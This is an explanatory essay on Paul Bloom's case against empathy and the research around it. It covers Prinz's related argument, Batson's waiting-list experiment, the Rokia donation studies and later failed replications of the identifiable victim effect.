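# Paul Bloom's "Against Empathy" and the case against making moral choices by how they feel

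## What Bloom argues and what he means by empathy

*Against Empathy: The Case for Rational Compassion* (2016) is a book by the psychologist Paul Bloom, who taught at Yale when he wrote it. Bloom argues that feeling what other people feel is a bad way to decide what to do for them. He thinks we would do better to care about people without sharing their pain and to use reasoning to decide how to help, which he calls rational compassion. This goes against much conventional opinion. Barack Obama has said that America suffers from an "empathy deficit", and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen explains evil as the erosion of empathy. Bloom counted more than 1,500 books with "empathy" in their titles or subtitles.

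Bloom (2013) first made the case in *The Baby in the Well*, a New Yorker article arguing that the moral pull of other people's suffering is less trustworthy than it seems. The title refers to Kathy Fiscus and Jessica McClure, two small girls who fell into wells four decades apart and held the attention of the United States. The article described empathy as "parochial, narrow-minded, and innumerate" and focused mainly on public policy. In a companion piece that same week, quoted in the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy's *Culture of Empathy Builder*, Bloom allowed that empathy might be essential to intimate relationships and that nobody would deny parents should feel it for their children.

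In August 2014 the Boston Review published Bloom's longer essay, *Against Empathy* (Bloom, 2014), with replies from philosophers, psychologists and writers, including Baron-Cohen and Peter Singer. By the time the book came out two years later, his claim had broadened. In a public talk that December, Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom said that a parent does better not to share a teenager's panic over unfinished homework, and that friends should respond to our moods instead of mirroring them. This broader claim is harder to defend than the 2013 one, because an official choosing between strangers can look up the numbers, but a parent mostly can't.

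### Feeling, understanding and caring

Bloom went with his uncle, who had cancer, to see doctors in Boston. His uncle got on best with the ones who were confident, clear and honest, and who did not mirror his worry.

Suppose a patient is waiting to hear about a scan. A doctor whose own stomach tightens as the patient talks is feeling emotional empathy. A colleague who notices the fear and works out that the patient dreads the treatment more than the disease, while feeling little herself, is using what psychologists call cognitive empathy. Compassion is wanting the patient to be less afraid and better off, and so taking twenty minutes to explain the scan. The same doctor may do all three at once, but Bloom's argument depends on the fact that she doesn't have to.

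In this report, "empathy" alone means emotional empathy, as it does for Bloom. In *Against Empathy*, he defines it as "the act of coming to experience the world as you think someone else does". The words "as you think" matter because a person can empathise with a feeling that the other doesn't have. Bloom equates this with what the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith called sympathy, in which we "become in some measure the same person" as the other. He regards cognitive empathy as a form of intelligence, useful to anyone who wants to do good and equally useful to con men and torturers. In his 2014 essay, quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*, he describes compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". Compassion also has a wider reach, because I can feel it for earthquake victims as a group or for people not yet born, whereas to feel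 someone's pain I need a particular person in mind, real or imagined.

Bloom can take his description of empathic feeling from Adam Smith, but not the idea that the feeling separates cleanly from understanding. Masterson (2020), in *Against Bloom*, points out that Smith never split sympathy into a feeling part and a thinking part. In Smith's examples, a mother sympathises with her sick infant through knowledge that the infant lacks, and people sympathise with the dead, who feel nothing.

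### The complaint about the word

Many critics think Bloom's argument succeeds only because of how he defines empathy. In Current Affairs' *Empathy* (2017), Nathan J. Robinson writes that Bloom uses the word so unusually that he attacks a position few people hold and avoids the stronger one they do hold. Robinson argues that people who urge us to understand others also urge us to be kind to them, so the fact that psychopaths can understand people too hardly matters. The ethicist Stephen Pope, reviewing the book for Commonweal, wondered whether anyone believes that feeling what others feel is strictly necessary for moral goodness, let alone sufficient. At the Carnegie talk, the psychiatrist Marlin Mattson told Bloom that empathy in fifty years of clinical work was different from the empathy in the lecture: "We don't necessarily actually feel the pain, but we begin to understand it".

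In the interview *The Trouble with Empathy* (Kirkpatrick), Bloom says that psychologists tend to use "empathy" his way and that English has no better term for what he is describing, but he doesn't mind if others use it differently. He supports medical school courses called empathy training when they teach doctors to listen to patients and respect them. But he insists that there is also a real disagreement that goes beyond the choice of word. Some doctors have told him that they need to feel at least some of what the patient is going through. Others say they can manage without that feeling now but would never have come to care about patients if they hadn't once had it. Bloom thinks both groups are wrong.

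Robinson still has a point about the size of the opposition. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Bloom lists among empathy's champions, responded to the 2013 article by agreeing that empathy is inherently biased towards one's own group and could even be dangerous. In remarks that the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy published, he objected to the idea that anyone could separate empathy from rationality. Obama's appeals to see the world through the eyes of a laid-off steelworker also sound at least as much like calls for understanding as calls to share pain.

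The definition can't settle whether sharing a feeling and caring about a person can occur separately, which is a question of fact. In his final reply in the 2014 exchange, as the Boston Review summarised it, Bloom said the idea that compassion and empathy come as "a package" is "almost surely mistaken". He later studied the question with Matthew Jordan and Dorsa Amir, using questionnaires. In the abstract that the Center reprints, they report that items about feeling what others feel and items about concern for others fell into separate statistical clusters. So people can score high on one and low on the other. Whether someone can be trained to replace empathy with compassion is a separate question.

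### The argument, step by step

Put together from the book and the talk, the argument runs as follows.

1. Empathy works like a spotlight, and needs a particular person to fall on. Bloom (2017), in *Is empathy overrated?*, an extract from the book, asks readers to feel the pain of one troubled acquaintance, then of a second at the same moment, then of ten. Bloom thinks that one or two is the limit.
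2. Where the light falls depends on how close, how similar, how attractive and how vividly presented a person is. (Football fans, for example, respond less to the pain of a rival supporter than to that of one of their own.) None of this measures how badly people need help, or how many of them there are.
3. We can make moral judgements without empathy. Cheating on taxes and throwing rubbish out of a car window are wrong, though there is no particular victim to feel for.
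4. Acting on empathy can do harm. Suppose that a faulty vaccine makes an eight-year-old called Rebecca Smith very ill, and that stopping the vaccine programme would cost a dozen other children their lives. Anyone can feel for Rebecca. Nobody can feel for the dozen, because nobody knows which children they would be.
5. Other motives can get us to act: guilt, shame, worry about our reputation, and above all compassion.

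From this Bloom concludes that when we decide what to do, compassion should supply the motive and reasoning should choose the act.

Bloom's best illustration is Newtown, Connecticut, where a gunman murdered twenty children and six adults at a school in 2012. So many presents arrived that the town had to find hundreds of volunteers to store them, and more kept coming after officials begged people to stop. Millions of dollars went to a fairly affluent place, some of it from much poorer ones. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year, and Bloom admits that he had never thought about them until he looked up the figure. He also admits that part of the difference is novelty, since Newtown was a single shocking event and the killings in Chicago were ongoing. That weakens the example somewhat, because people who didn't feel others' pain might still give too much attention to rare events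 in the news.

The examples of tax cheating and litter show only that empathy is unnecessary, and it could still be helpful, just as a map can help someone who could have found the way without it. The same goes for an example from the Chinese philosopher Mencius, in which any normal person would pull a drowning child out of shallow water without first imagining the parents' grief. To show that empathy is better avoided, Bloom also needs to show that it does harm and that there are good substitutes. His own complaint is that empathy's "negatives outweigh its positives" and that there are better alternatives. A list of bad cases can't establish by itself that the negatives outweigh the positives.

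### When a feeling counts as evidence

The argument rests on the principle that a feeling is evidence about a choice only if it varies with what makes the choice better or worse. If my distress doubled whenever the number of victims doubled, its strength would be some evidence of the disaster's size. But if it jumps when I see a photograph and doesn't change when the death toll rises, its strength mostly reflects the photograph.

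Few feelings fail this test completely. People do, for example, feel more pity for a starving child than for a bored one. So applying the principle means comparing empathy with whatever would replace it. The principle applies equally to anger, compassion and calculation, and Bloom accepts this for reasoning. He cites Robert Jay Lifton's study of the doctors who experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. They were clever men who talked themselves into atrocity, and Bloom says they would have done better to listen to their hearts.

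The principle also gives no guidance until someone defines "better". Bloom defines it mostly by outcomes. The Claremont Review of Books describes his provisional standard as "an enlightened consequentialism", consequentialism being the view that we should judge acts by how good their results are. When he discusses trigger warnings, the notices some lecturers give before distressing material, he remarks that the arguments on both sides concern people's welfare, and asks what else they could concern. He also cares about fairness. He thinks it is plainly wrong to give someone more money because of the colour of her skin, and he objects when sympathy lets one patient jump a fair queue. When a member of the Carnegie audience asked him who decides what is right, Bloom said that he thinks "there are moral facts" and that he could hardly call empathy a moral mistake if moral mistakes didn't exist.

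A reader can accept every experiment and still disagree with Bloom here. Almost nobody would defend skin colour or good looks as reasons to help one person over another, but many would defend closeness. Someone who believes that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers will say that a stronger feeling for one's own children reflects a real obligation. Bloom doesn't expect family feeling to go away, and in the Kirkpatrick interview he asked only that Americans acknowledge, "at least intellectually", that an African life and an American life are worth the same.

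Bloom is also less hostile to empathy than his title suggests. He says no source of pleasure beats it, and that it is part of sport, sex and fiction, and of watching a child see fireworks for the first time. He agrees with David Hume that we need some emotional push, as well as reason, before we act. He also grants that empathy can be a "moral spark", but adds that racism can be one too, as when a racist appeal wins support for a war that happens to be just. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Empathy, Anger and the Richness of Life* (2017), rightly describes Bloom's case as mainly practical and not quite as absolute as Bloom's own summaries make it sound.

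### Prinz's earlier case, and where it differs

Jesse Prinz wrote against empathy before Bloom did, and used the same title. In his philosophy paper *Against Empathy* (Prinz, 2011), he defines empathy almost exactly as Bloom does, asks whether moral judgement depends on it, as Hume seems to have thought, and goes through the ways in which it might.

He argues that empathy is not a component of moral judgement, because the person judging doesn't feel what the person affected feels. If you help a stranger, the stranger feels grateful, while I, an approving onlooker, feel admiration. If you rob someone, the victim may feel despair, but I feel anger at you, and I can feel it on behalf of a victim who hasn't yet noticed the theft. Empathy also doesn't have to cause the judgement. I can condemn the emperor Nero without picturing anyone he harmed, and classifying an act as stealing is enough to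 make me disapprove.

Psychopaths lack empathy and have a poor grasp of morality, which suggests that a lack of empathy in childhood impairs moral development. Prinz replies that psychopaths also feel less fear and sadness, and that punishment relies on these emotions to teach ordinary children that hurting people is wrong. As support, he cites research on autistic children, who learn moral rules and may have reduced empathy, but he concedes that the findings on their empathy conflict.

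Prinz comes closest to Bloom when he asks whether empathy is a reliable guide. He accepts that it sometimes alerts us to harm we would have missed, such as when a careless remark has hurt a friend. But the friend could have told us. And a person who relied on empathy would more readily condemn a good friend's insensitive spouse than the leader of a distant, murderous regime. An act is wrong because of the harm it does, and feeling that harm vicariously is at most a way of noticing it.

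Prinz's case is weaker on motives. He cites research in which empathy led people to help only when helping required little sacrifice. But in experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, some people who had been induced to empathise were willing to take electric shocks in another person's place. Prinz suggests that a mixture of expected guilt and expected reward might explain the result, though he admits that Batson had ruled out each of these on its own. Empathy therefore remains a possible motive, but Prinz needs only the narrower claim that it is not an indispensable one.

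Hume saw that our sympathies are biased and proposed correcting them by taking up a "general point of view". Prinz calls this bad psychology, because people rarely do it and empathy gets in the way. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, reply to Prinz and Bloom that imagining how others feel is partly voluntary, so reason can direct it towards people we would otherwise overlook. They claim only that this partly corrects the bias, and they concede that we can't empathize with large numbers of people.

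The two critics disagree about what should replace empathy. Bloom favours compassion and deliberation. Prinz holds that moral judgements are themselves made of emotion, and he relies on anger, disgust, guilt and admiration. He thinks concern, his nearest equivalent to Bloom's compassion, is admirable but secondary, because we often feel it only after judging that someone has been wronged. He says anger and guilt can extend to distant people because they attach to kinds of act, such as genocide, and not to individuals. But one of his own examples suggests that an emotion with wide reach can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. To show that people can be strongly motivated without empathy, he points to conservatives whose disgust drove them to campaign against gay marriage.

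### Effective altruism

Effective altruists already try to give in roughly the way Bloom recommends, using evidence and reasoning to find where a given sum or hour will help others most. Singer, the movement's best-known philosopher, cited them in support of Bloom in his reply to the 2014 essay. He writes that they typically donate at least a tenth of their income, and that some give half or more. One of them, Matt Wage, turned down a postgraduate place at Oxford for a job on Wall Street and within a year had earned enough to donate $100,000. Another, the pianist Rachel Maley, realised that the money she spent on her gym membership could be curing blindness, and wrote, "Numbers turned me into an altruist." Singer thinks such people are not especially empathic in the emotional sense, though he calls this observation "admittedly impressionistic". In a later exchange, he rejected the idea that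 they are coldly calculating.

These numbers are usually expected values or cost-effectiveness estimates. An action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a $10,000 grant has a one in five chance of preventing ten deaths and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.2 × 10, or two deaths prevented. A cost-effectiveness estimate divides the good by the money, which here gives $5,000 for each death prevented. If a rival programme raises incomes instead of saving lives, comparing the two also requires moral weights, which are figures for how much one kind of good is worth relative to another. Field data cannot supply these weights. Under this method, donors should follow the result even when their feelings favour another cause. Bloom told Kirkpatrick that he has "huge admiration" for people who live this way but is not one of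 them. He said that he has not donated a kidney and that he gives to the Special Olympics, a cause he has a personal connection to because his brother is severely autistic.

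## Moving one sick child up a waiting list

An experiment supports Bloom's objection to sympathy that lets a patient jump a fair queue. Daniel Batson, the psychologist who ran the electric-shock experiments, has spent decades arguing that empathy makes people altruistic. *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), which he wrote with Tricia Klein, Lori Highberger and Laura Shaw, presents evidence from two experiments that this altruism can be unfair. Bloom and Prinz have both used the experiment about a girl called Sheri Summers.

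### What the participants did

The participants, all American undergraduates, heard an interview with Sheri, a brave and bright ten-year-old with a fatal illness, whom the researchers had invented. She was some way down a list of children waiting for a drug that wouldn't save her but could make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers told participants that the company supplying the drug would let each of them move Sheri into the group getting help immediately, but that this would push back children who had waited longer or were more seriously ill.

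Before the interview, the researchers asked some participants to stay objective and others to "imagine how the child who is interviewed feels". Afterwards the participants rated how sympathetic, warm, compassionate and tender they felt, and then decided whether to move Sheri up the list. Of those who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

The paper's other experiment is evidence against the idea that imagining Sheri's feelings persuaded people she deserved the drug more. Participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks, and the researchers first led some of them to empathise with one worker in need. Those who then favoured that worker agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so they broke a rule they still accepted. Batson and his colleagues treat the wish to help someone we feel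 for and the wish to be fair as separate motives that can conflict. The evidence that people accepted the rule is less direct in Sheri's case, because it comes from the participants who had stayed objective, most of whom left the list as it was.

Moving Sheri is also harder to defend than the choices in most of Bloom's examples. She was a stranger to every participant, so the belief that parents owe more to their own children can't justify it. It can't be defended as producing a better result either, since some of the children she displaced needed the drug more than she did. Gregory Peterson, a philosopher who defends empathy against Bloom and Prinz, agrees that the choice looks clearly immoral. He examined five of the studies that Bloom and Prinz cite, and he thinks this is the only one with significant evidence that prompting people to empathise can lead them to act immorally.

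That relies heavily on one small sample of students. Direct repeats of the waiting-list experiment are hard to find, and an instruction to take someone's perspective doesn't always change what people do. In a study where 474 people split ten euros with an unknown recipient, a perspective-taking task made them feel more empathy but didn't change how they split the money. This result is a reason not to expect 73 per cent, or anything close to it, in other settings. It isn't a failed replication, though, because giving away one's own euros is different from giving away another child's place in a queue.

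### Empathy or compassion?

In his Carnegie talk, Bloom describes the second group's instruction as "Put yourself in her shoes. Feel her pain." Batson's wording was milder. A person can imagine how a sick child feels without feeling ill or frightened. The questionnaire measured participants' sympathy, warmth, compassion and tenderness, which Bloom distinguishes from empathy, but not whether they shared Sheri's suffering.

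Batson chose those words deliberately. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), he describes the emotion he studies as one felt *for* a person in need, and gives sympathy, compassion and tenderness as examples. The subtitle of the 1995 paper is "When Compassion and Justice Conflict". The experiment is therefore evidence against compassion at least as much as against empathy in Bloom's sense. Some participants may well have felt a little of Sheri's distress too, but the design can't show whether they moved her up the list because of that distress or because of tenderness.

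Bloom can accept this without giving up his conclusion, because he wants reasoning, not compassion, to choose the act. But he can't then use Sheri's case to show that compassion is the safer motive. If reasoning has to restrain compassion when one child is vivid and the rest are not, a defender of empathy can ask why reasoning couldn't restrain empathy in the same way. This is less of a problem for Prinz, who gives concern only a secondary place. In his reply to Bloom's 2014 essay, Prinz wrote that the question for policy is who needs us most, regardless of whose suffering happens to touch us.

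### From one list to "better off without it"

Bloom ended the talk with a much larger claim: "Empathy is morally corrosive, and we're better off without it." In *How the case against empathy overreaches*, the philosopher Riana Betzler objects to this kind of step, arguing that evidence about what our empathy is like doesn't justify a conclusion about what part it should play in ethics.

In the waiting-list experiment, the researchers asked participants to imagine one child's feelings, but not those of a child who would lose her place, perhaps a girl who had been in pain for longer and was expecting the drug that month. A test of empathy in general would need a group that imagined both. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that people who picture only one of the children affected tend to favour her.

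Later experiments by Batson suggest that whom people picture matters a great deal. *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* summarises two in which participants had to give a desirable task either to themselves or to another person. Those who imagined the other person's feelings felt more empathy and more often acted morally, which here meant giving the task away. Imagining *themselves* in the other's situation had no such effect. Participants who imagined the other person's feelings were picturing the one who stood to lose, and their empathy worked against selfishness. In Sheri's case, nobody had pictured the children who stood to lose.

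Persson and Savulescu's defence of empathy depends on our being able to choose whom to picture. They think empathy is imagining a feeling rather than literally having it. If you watch someone hit his thumb with a hammer, you imagine a pain like the one you believe he has, but your own thumb doesn't hurt. Much of this imagining is automatic, but some of it is under our control. If you learn that you will be in acute pain later today, you picture it at once and start looking for a way to avoid it. If you hear that the same pain will come next year, you hardly picture it at all. But you can remind yourself that it will be just as bad when it arrives, and make yourself imagine it properly. You will probably care more than you did, though still less than you would about pain later today.

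They think the same effort works for other people. Someone who notices that he has recoiled from a person because of dirt or deformity can see that neither makes that person's suffering matter less, and can deliberately imagine that suffering. For a group, they advise imagining what one arbitrary member suffers and then remembering that the suffering of each of the others is just as real. A participant who did this with the waiting list would pick some other child, imagine her month of waiting, and remember that there were more like her. They call the result reflective empathy.

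There is some evidence that feeling for one person can spread to others. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) induced empathy for a young woman with AIDS in one experiment and for a homeless man in another. Participants came away with more positive attitudes towards people with AIDS and towards homeless people in general. This helps less with a waiting list, because people can feel warmer towards every child on it but can't move them all to the front. The other children on Sheri's list were also sick and waiting for the same drug, yet most of the people who felt for Sheri still moved her ahead of them.

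Persson and Savulescu also argue that empathy can support fairness. Correcting an injustice usually requires sacrifice, and they doubt that people will make it for victims they don't care about. They allow that fair policies might be best devised without empathy, but doubt that we would be sufficiently motivated to follow them. Urbanska (2019) offers some support, finding that among 466 people, those more disposed to empathise perceived more injustice in situations of inequality. In a further study of 406 people, prompting empathy with the victim of an inequality was linked to perceiving injustice only indirectly, through identifying with the victim and feeling angry. These findings concern noticing unfairness, and people who notice it may still do nothing. The second study also concerns empathy with the person harmed by the inequality, which in the hospital case would mean empathy with the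 children Sheri would be moved ahead of.

Their sharpest point is against Prinz, who cites the waiting-list result as a sign of bias but says elsewhere that empathy is not very motivating. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if empathy were a weak motive, fewer people would have broken a fair rule to help a stranger.

### Who is doing the correcting

Bloom can reply that the reasoning involved in reflective empathy is enough to make the choice without the empathy. Before a participant can deliberately imagine another child, she has to know that the other children exist, and to choose fairly among them she has to know how ill each one is and how long each has waited. That information is enough to decide who should get the drug first. Imagining the children afterwards can't improve the decision and might make it worse, because some of them will be easier to imagine than others. If there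 are forty children on the list, nobody can empathise with all of them. Persson and Savulescu's method for groups amounts to imagining one child and then multiplying.

A review of Bloom's book in the magazine Prospect proposes reason as a "co-pilot" that takes over when empathy leads us wrong. Bloom might reply that if we can recognize empathy's mistakes only by reasoning, we should rely on reason from the start.

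Persson and Savulescu could grant nearly all of this. They want empathy to supply the motive, and they say reason can't replace it because reason needs something to set it going. They don't think compassion can replace it either, since in their view compassion is biased in the same ways and rests on empathy. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Ethical reasoning versus empathic bias* that empathy and rationality are compatible and that empathy need not impede equitable giving. But Persson and Savulescu need a stronger claim than compatibility, because Bloom could agree that a person can reason well while feeling empathy and still think the feeling adds nothing useful.

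The participants who stayed objective are more informative about motive than those who moved Sheri. Most of them kept to the list although nobody had asked them to feel anything for the other children, which fits Bloom's view that people can care about fairness without empathising first. But they only had to turn down an offer, and Persson and Savulescu are worried about cases where being fair requires a sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu would add that people may act from a habit of concern that grew out of earlier empathy, as when someone pulls a pedestrian back from the path of a bus with no time to imagine anything. A single session with undergraduates can't rule that out.

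Bloom prefers remedies that keep a bias from affecting decisions, whatever individuals feel. He compares the bias in empathy to racist bias, and says that trying hard not to be racist doesn't work very well. His favourite example is the symphony orchestras that began to hold auditions behind a screen. The judges may have remained as sexist as before, but they could no longer tell which players were women, and by Bloom's account men lost their advantage. A waiting list that ranks children by need and time works like that screen, but Batson's participants were given personal information that the list leaves out. For hospital queues, keeping interviews from the person who controls the list seems to me a better protection than either more empathy or less. That doesn't help a private donor, who has to choose whom to help without a list.

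### Do people want empathy to be equal?

Reflective empathy would be an odd recommendation if most people thought empathy should be partial. Fowler, Law and Gaesser (2021), in *Against Empathy Bias*, tested whether people think this in two online studies with 604 participants. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Empathy and a good Samaritan experiment* (2021), one study concerned empathy for people struggling with hunger, either close to home or in a foreign country, and the other concerned empathy for a family member and an acquaintance. Participants thought it more moral to feel empathy for the socially close person than for the distant one, but they judged equal empathy for everyone to be the most moral.

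This suggests that many people already hold the ideal the critics are defending, at least when asked about it. They may not be able to live up to it, though. The supervisors who favoured one worker did so even though they knew favouritism was less moral. And people may not want those close to them to be so impartial. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues, in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, note that most people prefer partiality in their close relationships and expect impartial altruists to make worse partners, although the altruists' actual partners don't report worse relationships. The studies by Fowler and her colleagues also concern how people should distribute *empathy*, so Bloom can still suppose that people would admire equal compassion just as much.

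### Can empathy be trained?

Prinz thinks the ideal is out of reach. He wrote that we can no more overcome empathy's limits than "ride a bicycle across the ocean". Peterson believes the whole case against empathy depends on this assumption. If empathy were fixed, like eye colour, we might have to work around it, but if people can change it, the sensible response to bad empathy is to improve it.

Peterson goes on to argue that empathy is a virtue. He defines a moral virtue as a disposition that people learn over time, that combines automatic responses with conscious thought, and that they need to function fully as moral agents. Following Aristotle, he says a virtue can go wrong through excess or deficiency. A person may empathise too much with people like himself and too little with everyone else. Peterson thinks the deficiency usually does more harm, since group violence becomes easier when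 people switch off their empathy for the victims. Although he doesn't think every moral judgement requires empathy, he claims it is part of how we learn to judge. For example, a child who sees another child hit in the face by a baseball doesn't need to work out that it hurts.

Bloom's argument, however, doesn't depend on empathy being unchangeable. As Persson and Savulescu point out, when he imagines designing a child, he says he would be wary of leaving empathy out and would make sure that reasoning could shape and override it. But he doubts that real people can shape their empathy enough to make it worth relying on. Peterson's evidence is mostly about whether empathy changes at all, rather than how far training can change it and in which direction. He cites work in which doctors who had received empathy training got better ratings for empathy from their patients. A doctor could earn such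 ratings by caring more about the patient in the room, without caring more about people who are absent, such as the children waiting behind Sheri.

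## One named child against millions in need

The children waiting behind Sheri Summers were few enough to fit on a list, but donors know most people in need only as a number. Bloom has these people in mind when he calls empathy innumerate. Researchers have tested that charge mostly by asking people for money, and their experiments have produced two separate claims. The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to one named or pictured person than to people described by statistics. Scope insensitivity means that concern rises little, or not at all, as the number of people affected rises. Writers often treat the two as one, but a person could show either without the other. Someone who gives $5 for a named child, $1 for a thousand unnamed ones and $2 for a million favors the named child but still responds to numbers. Someone who gives $3 to every appeal is insensitive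 to scope but doesn't favor named victims.

### Rokia

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known evidence for the identifiable victim effect. Research assistants approached people around a university in Pennsylvania and paid each five one-dollar bills for filling in a survey about technology. Each person also received an envelope and a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was desperately poor and at risk of starving. Another gave facts about hunger in Africa, for instance that food shortages affected more than three million children in Malawi and that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. People decided in private and sealed whatever they gave in the envelope.

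In the first experiment, people who read only about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and people who read only the statistics gave $1.17. Another experiment, with 159 people, added a letter that had both. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading only about Rokia, $1.14 after reading only the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both. Adding the statistics about millions of other hungry people to Rokia's story reduced the average donation by almost a dollar, even though the letter still asked for money for her.

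Small and her colleagues think that Rokia got more because people felt more sympathy for her, but their measurements support this only weakly. In the first experiment, they asked people how upset, sympathetic and touched they were, and whether they felt a moral responsibility to help. The answers were not reliably higher for Rokia than for the statistics. Stronger feelings went with larger donations in every group, but the correlation was higher among people who read only about Rokia (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39). So people may have relied more on their feelings in Rokia's case without having stronger feelings.

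### Thinking harder and giving less

Bloom wants reasoning to decide where help goes, but one result from the same experiments is awkward for him. Before the appeal, half the people in the first experiment read a short lesson on the identifiable victim effect. It explained that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and contrasted the $700,000 that Americans sent for Jessica McClure, the girl in the well, with the weak reaction to thousands of child deaths in car accidents. The average gift for Rokia fell to $1.36, while the average gift for the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. People had become consistent by giving less to Rokia rather than more to the statistical victims.

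Small and her colleagues tested whether readers had taken "more strongly" to mean "too strongly" and tried to please the researchers. They recruited another 99 people and told half of them instead that people react *less* strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and average gifts were between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group.

In the last experiment nobody learned about the effect at all. Some of the 165 participants did a page of arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet a minute travels in 360 seconds. Others answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". The letter about Rokia or the statistics came afterwards. These are the mean gifts from the three experiments that compared different ways of thinking:

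| What people read or did | Gift for Rokia | Gift for statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: letter only | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| First experiment: lesson, then letter | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Third experiment: letter only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Third experiment: Rokia and statistics together | $1.43 | – |
| Fourth experiment: questions about feelings, then letter | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Fourth experiment: arithmetic, then letter | $1.19 | $1.54 |

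The fourth experiment had no group that went straight to the letter, so by itself it can't show whether the arithmetic lowered the gifts for Rokia or the questions about feelings raised them. But $2.34 is close to what people gave her in the other experiments without doing either exercise first, which suggests that the arithmetic lowered the gifts.

"Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", Small and colleagues write. Bloom can fairly reply that the experiments didn't offer people the choice he cares about. They could give to the cause in the letter or keep the money, but they couldn't take the $2.83 they would have given Rokia and send it to Malawi instead. Calculating speeds in feet per minute is also a poor stand-in for working out whom to help. His proposal is for someone who already wants to help and is deciding where, so a fair test would give that person several places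 to send the money.

Small and her colleagues expect thinking to increase giving when people feel little for the victims at first, as they may for foreigners. They cite an experiment in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When participants had a distracting task to do at the same time, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their infection. Without the distraction, liberals helped those patients as much as the others, while conservatives still helped them less.

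They also make an argument that helps Bloom's critics. The money given to Jessica McClure could in theory have saved more lives elsewhere, but if nobody responded to individual victims, people might give much less overall, and that money might never have been donated. Charities seem to understand this when they put one child on a poster to raise money for a general cause. On this view, donors give because of what they feel, and the charity's staff then reason about where the money should go.

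### One child against eight

Rokia differs from the statistics both in having a name and a face and in being a single child. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied these separately. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, and said in both cases that a life-saving drug would cost 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000. Each shekel would therefore do eight times as much good for the group.

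When the students knew nothing else about the children, they showed scope insensitivity, offering an average of 47 shekels for one child and 44 for eight. When they also had ages, names and photographs, they offered 84 shekels for one child and 43 for eight, so the details raised offers only for a single child. These offers were hypothetical, but in a later experiment 78 students could give away real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned, and they gave an average of 6.37 shekels for one identified child and 3.22 for eight.

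Students in that last experiment also said they were more "worried, upset and sad" about the single child than about the group. The more distressed they were, the more they tended to give, though the correlation was only 0.23. Their ratings of sympathy and compassion were about the same for one child as for eight, and were not reliably related to how much they gave. This fits Bloom's view of compassion better than most of the evidence does, but as Kogut and Ritov point out, being upset may partly reflect a wish to relieve one's own discomfort.

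Some researchers think concern starts to fall well before the number of children reaches eight. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Experiments in Giving* (2010) describes an early test in which Swedish students who could give to both Rokia and a boy called Moussa gave less than those who could give to only one of them. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded in *Compassion fade* (2014) that the decline may begin with the second child. In their experiments, both real and hypothetical gifts were lower for two children than for one, although presenting the children as related to each other reduced the difference.

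Such a decline goes further than scope insensitivity, in which adding a second child would leave concern unchanged. If concern falls, a charity would raise more for the first child by not mentioning the second.

### The replications

The identifiable victim effect looked small when researchers first pooled the results. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis statistically combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. That accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation in how much people help. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, in a signed peer review, adds that the three studies with the greatest statistical power found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

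Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same studies and found moderate evidence of publication bias, which occurs when positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

They also ran a large preregistered replication of the Rokia study, committing to a plan of analysis before collecting the data. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists it as failed. Whether the victim was identifiable explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was only 0.3 per cent of that variation. Feldman calls the study a conceptual replication, meaning that it tested the original idea without copying every detail.

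The original letters were not well matched, so people might have preferred Rokia's because it was a better letter. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, note that her letter had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The other letter was a list of facts without a picture, didn't explain what a donation would do, and covered adults as well as children.

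Hart and his colleagues therefore wrote two nearly identical appeals, one about Rokia and the other about girls across Kenya. They showed these to 1,085 Americans, with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Neither the number of girls nor the image made a detectable difference to people's feelings or to how much they would give from a possible $50 prize. An earlier experiment with 924 people had compared appeals for one single mother, five, millions, or one alongside the millions, and it also found no difference. Hart and his colleagues acknowledge that their studies could reliably detect only effects of about 0.11 or more, so they could easily have missed one of 0.05. Participants were also promising part of a prize they probably wouldn't win, which is easier than handing over cash.

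The greater appeal of one child over eight has also failed to replicate. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment online with about 2,000 Americans; the original had 112 students. The special appeal of a single identified child explained about 6 per cent of the variation in offers in the original, but about 0.1 per cent in the replication, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants were no more distressed by one child than by eight, but they offered less when the children were Russian instead of American.

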